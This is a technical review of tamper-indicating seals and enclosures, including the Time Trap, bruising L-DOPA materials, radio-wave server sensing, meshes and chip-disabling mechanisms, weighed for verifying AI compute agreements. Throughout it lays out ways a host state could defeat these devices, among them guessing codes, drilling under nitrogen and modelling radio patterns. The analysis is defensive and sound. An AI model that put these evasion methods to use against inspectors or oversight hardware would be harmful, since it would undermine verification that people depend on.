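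The threshold problem remains, but it is now in the error correction. If the chip corrects too few errors, a warm day could destroy the key, and if it corrects too many, the key could survive a gentle lift. This would be a serious problem on a server, whose temperature rises and falls with its workload. A different Los Alamos National Laboratory seal, for example, has eight resistors drawn by laser on a film of graphene oxide. The film is highly sensitive to breakage, which is useful, but also to heat and humidity. The team simulated each kind of tampering 100 times and found that a more stable material could eliminate the false alarms.

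An intruder might also attack the connection between the film and the chip. Sandia's simplest design leaves this connection unprotected, so an intruder could measure the film's output, remove the film and feed the same values to the chip. Hamlet and colleagues suggest covering part of the film with a second chip that encrypts the values. They consider the simple version adequate for shipments of medicine, but recommend the encrypted one for nuclear non-proliferation. An AI agreement would need the encrypted one too. A Sandia manager told Lab News that the seal's signature "cannot be counterfeited", but the article doesn't include results from any attempt to counterfeit it.

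Even a perfect SecuritySeal would identify only the surface it sticks to. To confirm which accelerator board is inside, an inspector needs a fingerprint of the board itself. A PUF in the accelerator chip would identify the chip, but the host could still alter the board around it. Hamlet, Martin and Edwards (2017), in *Unique Signatures from Printed Circuit Board Design Patterns and Surface Mount Passives*, tried to fingerprint whole boards from small variations in their wiring, resistors and capacitors. They built ten boards to the same design. Signatures from the best wiring patterns differed between boards in about half of their bits, which is ideal, but signatures from some other patterns barely differed. The test was small and took place in a temperature-controlled laboratory. The wiring patterns were also added to the boards for the purpose, so inspectors would need to persuade accelerator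 makers to add something similar.

### A secret that means "not yet opened"

An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of an opening until the inspector arrives. Johnston's team, which had defeated hundreds of seals in tests, saw this as the basic flaw, because an intruder can use the time to erase or repair the evidence, or replace the seal with a new one. The team proposed "anti-evidence" seals. The inspector stores a secret in the seal when fitting it, and the seal erases the secret as soon as it detects an opening. If the seal still holds the right secret at the next inspection, it has not detected an opening. An intruder has no mark to repair, and even a perfect copy of the hardware fails inspection without the secret.

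SecuritySeal's vanishing key has much the same effect. The Los Alamos version is simpler, and the team built several prototypes. In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues describe the Time Trap, a small battery-powered device made from about $8 of parts that sits inside the container. It works as follows:

1. The inspector presses a button, and the device picks a secret key between 1 and 65,535, based on the exact microsecond of the press. The inspector notes the key, puts the device in the container and closes it.
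2. Every minute, the device uses the key and the time to calculate a two-letter code. The calculation, called a hash, is hard to reverse. The display stays blank.
3. When a sensor detects that the container is open, the device erases the key within microseconds. It then permanently displays the time of the opening and the code for that minute.
4. The inspector checks that the displayed time is the time at which they opened the container, and that the letters are right for that time and key.

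Suppose the host opens a server at 2:14 one night in May. The display freezes at that time with the letters RF. The host can build a fake Time Trap that shows the correct time when the inspector arrives in September, but the fake must also show the correct letters for that minute, and the key needed to generate them is gone.

The host could guess the two-letter code, but gets only one attempt. Each letter comes from a set of 13 that are easy to tell apart, so there are 13 × 13 = 169 possible codes, and a blind guess has a 1 in 169 (0.59%) chance of being right.

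The host could also try to work out the key from RF. With 65,535 keys and 169 codes, about 388 keys would produce RF at 2:14, which Johnston and colleagues round to 400. A random guess among them has about a 0.26% chance of being the right key. A host that knew the hash method could instead calculate the September code for all 388 keys and choose the most common one. If the hash spreads its outputs randomly, seven or eight keys would typically share that code, giving the host about a 2% chance of being right. A second code from the same key would help the host far more, because it would cut the 388 candidates to two or three. This is a good reason to keep the display blank until the container opens.

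A 98% risk of being caught might deter a covert adversary, meaning a host that would cheat only if it expected to get away with it. The design also makes it hard for a lazy inspector to cheat. If headquarters keeps the key, the inspector has to open the container and read the letters to report them correctly. The inspector can send the letters over an ordinary phone line because an eavesdropper can't reuse them.

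The Time Trap is inconvenient for servers because opening the case triggers it, even for an authorised repair. Someone the inspector trusts then has to restart it with a new key before it can detect another opening.

### What a longer key would fix

The short key and two-letter code are the easiest parts of the prototype to improve. A modern version could use a 128-bit key, which has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many for anyone to list the keys that fit a given code. The longer key alone would not stop a lucky guess, because a two-letter display has only 169 possible codes. An eight-letter display would have about 816 million. With a well-studied hash, the designers could also publish the method, which would suit an AI agreement in which both sides inspect each other's devices.

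Longer keys don't help if the sensors miss an opening. The basic Time Trap uses a light sensor, which works well in a container that is dark inside. But a server has air vents and indicator lights, and an intruder could work in the dark. The device can monitor up to 14 more sensors, including ones for tilt, magnetism and body heat, and it checks them in an unpredictable order. But a server's fans, hot components and changing electric currents could set off many of these sensors. Making them less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let an intruder do more without being detected, which is the same tradeoff as in the table of thresholds.

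An intruder might also try to disable a seal by slowly draining its battery, so the Time Trap erases its key when the voltage falls too low. It also erases the key if the temperature changes too quickly. Johnston and colleagues admit that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish a dead battery from tampering. Sandia's RMSA seal partly addresses failures by regularly reporting its own condition, but Johnston argued against such reports because they complicate the device and may create new weaknesses. Without them, an inspector who finds in September that a battery died in April would have no reliable evidence for the months in between.

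If the clock drifts by three seconds a day, it will be off by about nine minutes after six months. The inspector would have to accept times within that margin, so the host could open the server just before the inspection without being detected. To prevent this, Johnston suggests guarding the container for at least as long as the possible error before opening it.

Finally, the inspector has to trust the equipment that checks the seal's answer. The Time Trap needs no special reader, but someone has to calculate the correct letters, probably on a computer. If the host has tampered with that computer, it could accept any code or leak the key. A security camera could also expose the key by filming the inspector writing it down. SecuritySeal's reader holds only a public key, but a rigged reader could still report that a broken seal had passed. Besides keeping the reader away from the host, the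 inspector could send the seal's raw answers to headquarters for a second check, and occasionally test the reader on a damaged seal that should fail.

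## Enclosures whose walls show damage

An intruder who cannot defeat the seal on a door can cut through the wall instead. Smartt and Gastelum, who surveyed the field for Sandia in 2015, define a tamper-indicating enclosure as one that can reveal this attack. In a passive enclosure, the evidence stays in the wall material. The inspector has to find it, and a repaired hole may be only a millimetre or two wide.

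By 1991, Sandia was collecting enclosure designs for arms control inspectors. *Survey of High Security Tamper-indicating Enclosures* (Black, 1991) covered commercial products as well as Sandia's own. Black assumed that the attacker would have the resources of a national laboratory and that the enclosures needed to detect a determined attack, not prevent it. Both assumptions suit a state that hosts its own AI servers. Such a state could machine a matching panel or mix a matching paint to hide a repair. Black did not try to assess each product's weaknesses, so the survey describes what the designs were for but is not evidence that they worked.

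An inspectorate can have its own equipment cabinets built from almost any material, but Smartt and Gastelum note that a facility may not allow anyone to coat or modify its containers. In a data centre, the inspector could therefore choose the material for the box around a network tap, but probably not for the case of a server.

### What the inspector looks for

The IAEA often uses anodised aluminium, including for its surveillance cameras and the RMSA seal. Anodising is an electrical or chemical process that covers the metal with a layer of aluminium oxide, which has a different texture and crystal structure from the metal beneath. A cut exposes the bare metal, and to hide it an intruder would have to restore the layer to match its surroundings. The agency also powder-coats some cabinets, which makes repairs easier to notice.

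An inspector checks these surfaces by looking and feeling for anything odd. Smartt, who led Sandia's later work on enclosures, told Rock-Torcivia (2025) in *R&D 100 Winners protecting nuclear materials* that inspectors can struggle to tell an ordinary scratch from tampering. Smartt, Corbin and colleagues warn in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response* that the method is slow and can miss subtle attacks. Even at five minutes per rack, one inspector would need about three working weeks to examine 1,400 racks. Data-centre technicians would also add new scratches with every repair.

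Patterned materials, such as the swirled plastics in some seal bodies, give the inspector something more definite to compare. For larger objects, Sandia has used a shrink wrap made of several films printed with different ink patterns. Someone wraps the object in continuous layers and heats them, and the inspector photographs the overlapping patterns. On a later visit, an inspector compares the wrap with the photograph, which is less subjective than judging scratches but still slow over a large surface. Shrink wrap would block airflow to a running server, so it would suit a crate of stored accelerators better.

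Glass and ceramic are quicker to check because they tend to shatter when cut, and the fragments are hard to put back together. Sandia and Savannah River National Laboratory built a ceramic seal body with a transparent coating that glows under ultraviolet light, so an inspector can look for damage to the coating as well as for cracks. Brittle materials also break by accident, so they are a poor choice for a large panel that technicians handle every week. Heat would be less of a problem than breakage. DeVolpi, of Argonne National Laboratory, describes a prototype ceramic lock that tolerates extreme temperatures. An inspector would use ultrasound to identify the lock and check that it was unbroken.

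Optical fibres can also run through a wall. In a passive version, the inspector shines light into the fibres during the visit, and a break stops the light from coming out at the other end. This gives a clear result for each fibre, but the fibres must lie close enough together that nobody can drill between them. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed such an enclosure for monitoring the dismantlement of nuclear weapons. Their 2012 paper, *A Passive Tamper Indicating Enclosure For Use Within A Nuclear Weapons Monitoring Regime*, also introduces a design based on acrylic.

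The Pacific Northwest team later adapted its fibre enclosure to protect an inspector's equipment in a host's facility. An AI inspector would need something similar to protect a network tap or power sensor. *Fiber Optic Tamper-Indicating Enclosure (TIE); A Case Study in Authentication* (Tanner, Anheier and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team changed the enclosure after exercises and expert advice. The team also had to work out how an inspector would confirm that the enclosure was the original.

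All these checks require access to every side of the enclosure. Smartt and Gastelum point out that inspectors often cannot see the back or underside of a large or fixed object. Servers in a rack hide most of one another's surfaces, so an inspector would have to slide each tray out, and possibly disconnect it, to examine the metal.

### A box inside a transparent box

In the early 1990s Sandia combined several of these methods in one container, which Bartberger describes in *Passive Tamper-Indicating Secure Container*. An aluminium box sits inside a clear plastic shell, with a gap of about half an inch between them. Only three small mounts cross the gap, so the inspector can see the whole surface of the inner box without opening the shell. The shell has one-way fasteners, so nobody can take it apart without visibly breaking it.

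Bartberger's team was testing clear coatings for the inside of the shell. Drilling through the shell would make the coating peel away and form a bubble or tear, which an intruder could not easily repair from outside. Glitter or hematite in the coating would give each shell a random fingerprint. The inner box could carry a second fingerprint that glows only under ultraviolet light. The plastic shell blocks ultraviolet light, so an intruder could not see the second fingerprint before breaking in.

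The inspector opens the container by cutting around the shell with a battery-powered saw, which takes less than three minutes. Laboratory staff can then examine the pieces from the inside. This gives much stronger evidence than a quick look on site, but every authorised opening destroys a shell. The air gap would also trap heat around a server. Bartberger planned to try the container on a video camera and its electronics, and it still seems better suited to small, seldom-opened monitoring equipment than to servers.

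### Reading metal walls with instruments

An inspector can use eddy currents to check metal containers that the host owns for tampering. Drilling, plugging or welding changes the metal's electrical and magnetic properties, and an instrument compares the new reading with an earlier one. *Visually Obvious Tamper-Indicating Enclosures based on 02-Sensitivity* (Smartt, 2020) shows a scan that picks out plugged holes one and two millimetres across. Sandia has also studied eddy currents for finding spliced seal wires.

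This method needs no change to the container, so it is one of the few that could work on an ordinary server case. But someone would have to scan every surface before and after, including around all the vents and seams, and the host might not allow the instrument into the room. The method also covers only the case. If a technician replaces a dented panel, the inspector needs a new reference scan.

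*Development of tamper-indicating devices to support the modernization of nuclear inventory management systems*, a 2025 conference paper, proposes devices to reduce manual checking of metal storage containers, which staff now seal with adhesive tags or cables and inspect by eye. The devices would permanently record unauthorised access, and their radio tags would let staff identify many containers at once without a clear view of each. Random physical variation would make each device hard to copy.

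In 2025 the design was still conceptual, although the team had begun working on how to manufacture it. The radio tags could make an inventory of stored accelerators much faster and reduce copying errors. The inspector would still need to read the device's tamper record and would need a way to check the container's other walls.

### A wall that bruises

Since about 2015, Sandia has tried to develop a material that makes damage obvious at a glance. Its engineers call it a "bleeding" or "bruising" material because a hole produces a permanent dark stain that spreads.

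The first versions used microcapsules, tiny shells that break under pressure and release a chemical. Three early compounds meant to glow when released were unstable within months. A more stable replacement glowed less strongly, and the inspector needed an ultraviolet lamp and a yellow filter to see it. The team then tried capsules of dissolved metal salts, which turn dark when they meet a second chemical in the surrounding plastic. Corbin (2021) reports in *Novel Tamper-Indicating Materials* that iron gave the strongest colour but oxidised easily, and that the team's yield of one of the main ingredients was only about 5%.

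Microcapsules remain attractive because they could be sprayed onto an existing wall, cabinet or circuit board. They have to survive bumps and normal handling but break when someone attacks the surface. On a server, they would also have to survive vibration and years of warming and cooling without staining the board.

Sandia had more success with L-DOPA, a chemical the body uses to make melanin, the brown pigment in skin and hair. *Visually Obvious Tamper-Indicating Enclosure based on 02-Sensitivity* (Smartt, Corbin and Livesay, 2020) describes a panel with three layers. The middle layer is silicone, which lets oxygen through easily, and contains small bubbles of L-DOPA in an alkaline solution. Clear epoxy on both sides keeps the air out. The team assembles the panel in a nitrogen-filled glovebox.

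If someone drills through the epoxy, oxygen enters the silicone and spreads from the hole. The oxygen makes the L-DOPA molecules join into larger molecules of melanin, which turns the pale yellow bubbles dark brown over about 24 hours. Plugging the hole or removing the oxygen does not reverse the reaction. Cody Corbin, the Sandia chemist who developed the material, told NEI Magazine that the stain can appear within an hour. The stain starts at the hole, so an inspector who arrives early enough can also see where the attack took place.

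Later versions hold the solution in coloured water beads, which are cheap, sold commercially and made of the absorbent material in nappies. The team chops the beads into small pieces, which settle in a random pattern of speckles. Corbin says in Sandia National Laboratories' *Bruised and bleeding* that a counterfeiter would have to put every red, blue and green piece in the right place. The speckles add protection against copying to the stain's protection against repair, but an inspector needs an earlier photograph to confirm the pattern.

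A well-equipped intruder might try to prevent the stain by keeping oxygen out. Sandia builds the material in nitrogen, and an intruder could fix a nitrogen-filled bag over part of the wall, drill inside it, and close the hole with fresh epoxy before letting the air back in. The repair might disturb the speckles or leave a visible join, but finding those signs would require the slow examination that the stain was supposed to replace. Sandia's published drilling tests relied on air entering the hole, so they did not test this attack. An inspectorate should have specialists try the attack before it uses the material against a state.

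### The puck and its early darkening

Sandia has made whole enclosures from the material, using acrylic tubes of different diameters. Its most detailed published results are for the puck, a loop seal 30 millimetres across and 15 millimetres high. A wire enters and leaves the puck through four soft plugs. Teeth inside, like those in a cable tie, let the wire slide in only one direction. If someone pulls hard the other way, a small plastic cone collapses and lets air into the filling.

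The plugs have to let a wire through while keeping air out, which White and colleagues call the hardest part of the design. Of 83 pucks assembled for testing, one darkened without tampering after leaving the glovebox, and four more did so after the team inserted the wires. If inserting wires spoiled seals at the same rate in the field, an inspector fitting 1,400 racks would lose about 70. Most of the early failures in the test appeared within two hours, so the inspector could probably replace the spoiled seals during the same visit.

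The team tested the remaining pucks as follows.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Drops from 1, 2 and 3 metres | No damage |
| Crushing with up to 350 pounds of force | No damage |
| Up to 4 days at –30, 30 or 40 °C | No visible change |
| Up to 4 days at 55 or 70 °C | Noticeable darkening |
| Up to 500 hours of on-and-off ultraviolet light | Similar darkening |
| 12 days touching a neutron source | Almost completely black |
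| 12 days about 15 to 20 cm from the source | Little or no visible change |

Pucks that had darkened in the heat still turned black within two hours when the team drilled into them, so the heat had not stopped the reaction. But it had made damage harder for an inspector to spot, because old pucks looked more like damaged ones.

Pucks also darkened with age alone, starting after two to four months at room temperature. After three or four months, some were dark enough for an inspector to mistake them for damaged ones. In a separate ageing study, about 20 untouched pucks looked damaged after 128 days. That is roughly a quarter of the total, which White and colleagues give as 70 in their slides and 85 in their paper. At that rate, a site with 1,400 sealed racks would have 330 to 400 false alarms. A host that had opened a few racks could claim that those seals had aged like the rest. An inspector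 also can't see the speckles in a fully black puck, which makes it harder to confirm that the puck is the original.

White and colleagues traced the problem to the plugs. They think the rubbery material dries out, becomes porous and lets small amounts of air through. Changing the filling or painting the plugs with clear nail polish did not help. Pucks without plugs still looked fresh after more than four months, but they cannot hold a wire. The problem should therefore matter less for enclosure walls, which do not need soft plugs, than for loop seals.

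Sandia's material won an R&D 100 award, an industry prize for new technology, in 2025, and the team hoped to license it to a local business in autumn 2026. Sandia National Laboratories' *Tamper Indicating Material for High-Value Assets* (2026), a market sheet from March, rates the material at technology readiness level 6 out of 9, which usually means that a prototype has worked in a realistic environment. Tests in extreme temperatures and after strong ultraviolet light were still under way. A US patent, *Tamper-indicating systems* (2026), followed in April. In the patented design, the outer casing must be thick enough to keep oxygen out for as long as the device is in use.

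Sandia told NEI Magazine that the IAEA, which has its own new seal, is not a customer for the puck. Smartt's *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* describes another version, developed with Oak Ridge for dry storage of spent fuel. It adds a chip for checking the wire from a distance.

### Years beside a hot server

The published temperature tests do not show that the puck would last for years on a running server. The longest test lasted four days, and none involved a server. White and colleagues saw no change at 40 °C, but a seal that lasts four days at that temperature could still fail within a month.

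The other results allow a rough estimate for 40 °C. If a puck darkens noticeably after about three months at 22 °C and four days at 55 °C, and each extra degree speeds up darkening by the same factor, it would darken in two to three weeks at 40 °C. The true figure could be quite different, because the pucks may not age so regularly, but nothing in the tests suggests that one would last six months in warm exhaust air. The front of an air-cooled server, where the cool air enters, would be a better position, but even at room temperature a puck would darken too soon for inspections six months apart.

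Smartt, Corbin and Livesay tried mixtures of water with glycerol or glycols that boil at 107 to 127 °C and freeze below –45 °C. These might prevent the solution from boiling or freezing, but they would not keep air out. The pucks darkened at 55 °C, well below the boiling point of water, apparently because air was getting in through the plugs.

Solid panels have a better chance because they don't need plugs. A server's cables and coolant pipes could pass through holes in a panel if the epoxy also lined the edges of each hole, although an intruder could then use the same holes without touching the filling. The panels would also insulate equipment that needs to lose heat. A box for a low-power network tap or a crate of accelerators in a cool storeroom avoids most of these problems. The inspector could also watch for the stain through a security camera and learn of damage within a day or so,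 without any electronics in the wall. But someone would first have to show that a panel can stay clear for at least six months, because the published record for plug-free pucks is only a little over four months.

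## Enclosures that sense intrusion and respond

An active enclosure contains sensors that check its walls, or the space inside them, while the inspector is away. When the readings change, it can record the time, erase its secret keys or disable the equipment inside. Erasing the keys can stop an intruder from stealing a signing key and using it to forge reports until the next inspection. But the enclosure needs its own power supply, and it has to distinguish an attack from harmless changes, such as a rise in temperature on a hot day, with nobody there to check.

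Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes research showing that physical access can undermine the signed statements of commercial chips, so an inspector who relies on such statements also needs a physical boundary around the chip. Encryption can reduce what the boundary has to protect. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, announced in 2026, encrypts the data on every link between its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. An intruder would therefore learn less from the wiring, but the boundary would still have to protect the chips, which hold the keys.

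### A mesh in the wall

The best-established sensor is a thin conductor that winds back and forth through the wall. A circuit inside the enclosure passes a small current through it and measures the resistance. If someone drills through the wall and cuts the conductor, the current stops. If the drill pushes two neighbouring stretches together, the current bypasses the length between them and the resistance falls. Other sensors measure capacitance, which is how much charge neighbouring conductors in the wall can hold between them. The capacitance changes when someone removes material from the wall or brings a metal tool close to it.

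*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests adding sensors for radiation, laser light, unusual voltages and rapid temperature changes. It also recommends a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot disable the whole system by reaching one circuit.

A mesh is much easier to fit around a small card than around a server. The server that Staat, Tobisch and colleagues used in *Anti-Tamper Radio* measures 45 by 76 by 9 centimetres and has a surface area of about 0.9 square metres. Covering it with tracks half a millimetre apart would take about 1.8 kilometres of conductor, and a fault anywhere along that length could cause a false alarm. Staat and colleagues also point out that nobody can reseal a mesh enclosure after opening it. That is acceptable for a card that is replaced when it fails, but expensive for a server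 that needs regular repairs.

### Walls that hold the key

A mesh can also work as a PUF, the kind of random physical fingerprint that Sandia's SecuritySeal uses. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, describes such a cover for circuit boards. Small manufacturing variations give each cover its own pattern of capacitances. When the device starts, it measures the pattern and derives a key from it, which can decrypt data the device needs. Drilling through the cover while the power is off changes the capacitances, so the device can no longer derive the key.

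The main advantage is that the cover needs no battery. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that deriving a key might take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. A running device would therefore still need active sensors. An intruder might also try to read the key while the device is using it. To prevent this, designers would have to arrange the circuits so that nobody could reach them without first destroying the cover.

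Losing the key stops an accelerator from working only if the accelerator needs the encrypted data. A manufacturer could encrypt the firmware, for example, but the same firmware would probably run on every accelerator of that model, so one leaked unencrypted copy could let the host restart them all. This is less of a problem for an inspector who mainly wants trustworthy reports, because each accelerator can have its own signing key, and leaked firmware would not restore that key.

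### Radio waves inside a server

Staat and colleagues tested a way to protect a whole server without putting sensors in its walls. They placed two antennas inside a metal case. One antenna sends a radio signal, which bounces off the walls, boards and cables and reaches the other by many routes. These reflections strengthen the signal at some frequencies and weaken it at others. A metal needle pushed into the case adds reflections and changes this pattern.

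The system takes a reference reading when the server is known to be intact, then keeps comparing new readings with it. The main version measured the signal's strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. If the strength at one frequency is *a* now and was *b* in the reference reading, the difference score is

(*a* − *b*)² / (*a*² + *b*²).

The score is 0 if nothing has changed and approaches 1 if one signal is far stronger than the other. The division keeps the strongest frequencies from outweighing the rest. The system averages the scores and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold. If the signal became 10% stronger at every frequency, the average would be about 0.0045.

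To imitate an attack, a robot lowered needles through holes that the team had already drilled in the lid.

| Enclosure | Needle diameter | Depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty aluminium box | 0.3 mm | About 10 mm | First noticeable change |
| Empty aluminium box | 0.1 mm | 16 mm | Reliable detection |
| Box containing a radio-absorbing mat | 0.3 mm | 45 mm | Detectable at all 416 holes |
| Running server, laboratory instrument | 1 mm | 40 mm | Detection at 114–116 of 117 holes |
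| Running server, cheap radio chips | 1 mm | 40 mm | Detection at 90–108 of 117 holes |

The server tests lasted ten days, with the fans running and the processors switching between idle and full load in a cycle of about three hours. Processor temperatures varied by more than 20 °C, which also changed the radio pattern. To reduce this effect, the team took 300 readings under varying loads before the test and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. A manufacturer could calibrate each server the same way without attacking it first.

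These are good results for a needle one millimetre wide in a noisy metal box, but they provide little evidence about the false alarm rate. The team chose the threshold so that none of the normal readings in the test would trigger a false alarm. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, a server that averaged one false alarm a fortnight would have about a 50% chance of going ten days without one. If 1,400 enclosures each raised one false alarm a year, the site would have almost four a day.

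The detection rates also leave out part of the server. A needle could enter through 170 of the holes in the lid, but the team excluded 53 of these, nearly all in an area that the antennas barely covered. More antennas could improve detection there. Detection is also weak close to the walls. The main circuit board sits near the bottom of the case, and Staat and colleagues expect that protecting its underside would require a redesign.

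The prototype was also slow. It averaged ten readings for each comparison, and the laboratory instrument took about a quarter of a second per reading, so a comparison took about two and a half seconds. The team thinks further engineering could shorten this. The team tested only metal needles. Tools made of other materials might disturb the signal less, but a real intruder would probably have to drill the holes, which might disturb it more.

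The measuring equipment sat outside the server during the tests, but a finished product would need it inside, where the system could protect it too. The test server was also much less powerful than an AI server, whose stronger fans or flowing coolant could make the radio pattern less stable.

For servers, the radio method has a big advantage over a mesh because the system can take a new reference reading after a technician finishes an authorised repair and closes the case. But someone the inspector trusts would have to check the server before the new reading, or it could include whatever the technician had added.

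### A sealed room and twenty mirrors

Several of the same researchers later applied the idea to a whole room in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023). They wanted to check that stored nuclear warheads had not moved, and they also mention data centres as a possible use.

In this system the host operates the antennas, so it could record the correct signal and send the recording after removing a warhead. Tobisch compares this to "sticking a photo in front of a surveillance camera" in Ruhr University Bochum's *Monitoring nuclear weapons stockpiles with radio waves*. The team's solution was to add 20 rotating mirrors that change the radio pattern. It works as follows:

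1. The inspector visits once, installs the antennas and mirrors, and has the room sealed.
2. The inspector chooses many random combinations of mirror positions, records the radio pattern for each and keeps the list secret.
3. Later, from home, the inspector sends the host one of these combinations. The host turns the mirrors, takes a measurement and returns it within a short, agreed time.
4. The inspector compares the measurement with the recorded pattern and never uses that combination again.

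The inspector has to ask the questions in quick succession, perhaps a minute apart, so that the host has too little time to alter the room between them. To avoid using up the list, the inspector can also send random combinations that are not on it. The inspector can't check the answers to these, but the host doesn't know which questions are on the list and so has to answer every one honestly.

The team tested the system in a six-metre steel container holding empty drums. The patterns remained recognisable for four weeks. Moving a drum by about a millimetre caused a clear mismatch, and moving it by 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it.

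A host that wanted to cheat by measuring every combination of mirror positions in advance would need more than ten billion years. Each mirror has about eight positions that differ enough to matter, so 20 mirrors give about 10¹⁸ combinations, and each measurement takes 0.4 seconds.

A machine-learning model might need far fewer measurements to predict the rest. Tobisch and colleagues trained neural networks on up to 1.28 million measurements, but this was not enough to fool the inspector with 16 to 20 mirrors. They estimated that a successful attack would need about 3 million measurements for 16 mirrors and 11 million for 20. Collecting 11 million would take around eight weeks. The host could then open the room and use the model's predictions to answer the inspector's questions.

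Eight weeks is too short for an agreement that relies on the system for six months or more, but adding mirrors would lengthen that time. If the difficulty keeps growing at the same rate as between 16 and 20 mirrors, about 25 mirrors would force a host to spend six months measuring. A real system should have a wide margin above that, because machine learning has improved since 2023.

Unlike most active systems, this one does not require the inspector to trust any electronics on the host's premises. But it only works if everything in the room stays still. It could protect a store of switched-off accelerators, but not a working data hall, where fans and technicians would constantly change the pattern.

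### Cameras and cryptographic modules already in use

The IAEA already uses active tamper protection in its surveillance cameras. According to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, its Next Generation Surveillance System camera has a tamper-indicating housing and batteries that can run it for long periods without outside power. Inside the camera, a secure core with active tamper protection contains the image sensor, the critical electronics and the cryptographic secrets. Three layers of cryptography protect the data.

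Putting the image sensor in the core makes it harder for an intruder to feed false pictures to the electronics that sign them. A network tap for an AI data centre could use the same layout, with its light detectors and signing key in a small, heavily protected core. Such a core would be much easier to build than an active enclosure for a whole server, because it would give off little heat and the inspector's side could design it from scratch. But the core could not protect the cable outside the box. The IAEA had a similar problem with its monitor for uranium enrichment plants, whose parts sit in several sealed boxes. Special tubing connects them, and a special paint shows attempts to tamper with the device.

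Cryptographic modules, which store and use secret keys for banks and cloud companies, are the other main precedent. Staat and colleagues illustrate the difference between levels 3 and 4 of the US standard, FIPS 140, with two examples. An Amazon module certified for level 3 physical security has a hard metal case with a removable cover, and a switch erases the keys when someone opens the cover. IBM's 4767, a plug-in card certified at level 4, has a mesh around its circuits as well as voltage and temperature sensors. The mesh can detect a hole in the enclosure wall, which a cover switch may miss.

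HashiCorp's product page *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1, from the firm Private Machines, as the first "cloud-ready server" certified at level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reported that, as of April 2025, four devices had the top rating, all from IBM or Private Machines. None was publicly known to have been broken, although an older IBM module had been.

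Certification means that a particular device has met a published list of requirements, such as erasing its secrets after an intrusion. It doesn't test whether the rest of the hardware stops working afterwards, so an accelerator could in principle pass at level 4 and still train a forbidden model after its keys were erased. It also doesn't show how much a state would have to spend to break into the device. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but could not estimate the cost per device.

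A state might spend months and millions of dollars to open one enclosure, but a large training run would require thousands of accelerators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommends dividing adversaries into tiers instead of asking whether a device is "tamper-proof". Such tiers seem more useful than a certificate for planning an AI agreement, especially since a rival state might not trust an American certificate.

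### Erasing the keys or disabling the chip

Erasing an accelerator's keys prevents an intruder from forging its reports or decrypting its stored data. But the accelerator can still do calculations, so the host could remove it from the enclosure and use it in secret. The inspector therefore also needs to notice when the accelerator's reports stop. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each accelerator send frequent "all OK" signals and that someone investigate any missing signals.

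This may be enough to deter a covert adversary, but it would not stop a host that openly abandoned the agreement and kept the hardware. To prevent later misuse, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before an intruder can disconnect the mechanism. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) proposal includes three ways to do this:

| Method | How it disables the accelerator | Main difficulty |
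|---|---|---|
| Capacitors | They release stored charge and damage critical circuits with excessive voltage | They must stay charged |
| Antifuses | High voltage permanently connects tiny links inside the chip, which then no longer works | The manufacturer must design them into the chip |
| Nanothermite | A reactive material on the chip's surface burns at high temperature | The method is still experimental |

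Capacitors could be the quickest to introduce because they don't require changes to the main chip. Antifuses would be harder to remove, but the host's existing accelerators wouldn't have them. The flexHEG paper estimates that it would take one to four years to add new hardware to all leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for those accelerators to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

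Every active response needs stored energy, because otherwise an intruder could disable it by unplugging the server before opening it. Staat and colleagues argue that the system must treat even a temporary loss of power as tampering, since it can't detect an intrusion while the power is off. The enclosure must therefore respond before its battery runs too low to power the response. If the response is to destroy the accelerator, letting the battery run down in storage could destroy an accelerator that nobody has tampered with.

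False alarms also cost much more when the response destroys hardware. If an enclosure erases its keys by mistake, an inspector can examine the hardware and install new ones, but if it destroys an accelerator, the host has to buy another. If 1% of enclosures did this each year, a site with 100,000 accelerators would lose about 1,000 a year, or 4% of its hardware over four years. AI developers might accept extra costs of 1–2% in typical circumstances and 5% if regulations required it, according to a guess in the flexHEG paper. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, replacements would use up most of the 5%, leaving little for the enclosures themselves.

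A manufacturer would have to run about 300 enclosures for a year without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the annual false-alarm rate was below 1%. The published radio test covered one server for ten days.

False alarms might also come in groups. If the cooling failed, thousands of enclosures could detect the same sudden rise in temperature and disable their accelerators together. One compromise would be to erase the keys after the first suspicious reading and disable the accelerator only if several kinds of sensor detected an intrusion. But this would give an intruder more time to interfere with the disabling mechanism.

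The host would also worry that a rival could trigger the mechanism deliberately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the tamper sensors and response separate from the processor that checks the rules, to prevent anyone from triggering them remotely. A host would probably want to verify this separation itself before installing such devices in its most valuable data centres.

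### Prototypes for AI hardware

In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Mehmet Sencan argued that destroying a chip gives stronger protection than erasing its keys, because an adversary with enough time might recover secrets from a chip that survives. Licensed specialists carried out eight tests with small explosive charges on data-centre GPUs. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect.

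The project, funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation, showed that an explosive can destroy a GPU, but it did not connect the charges to tamper sensors, which are the harder part. The presentation called the approach suitable for immediate deployment, but also listed permits, safe containment and transport certification as remaining work. Technicians might reasonably refuse to work in a hall with thousands of explosive charges, and a host state would object even more strongly if a rival had designed the triggers.

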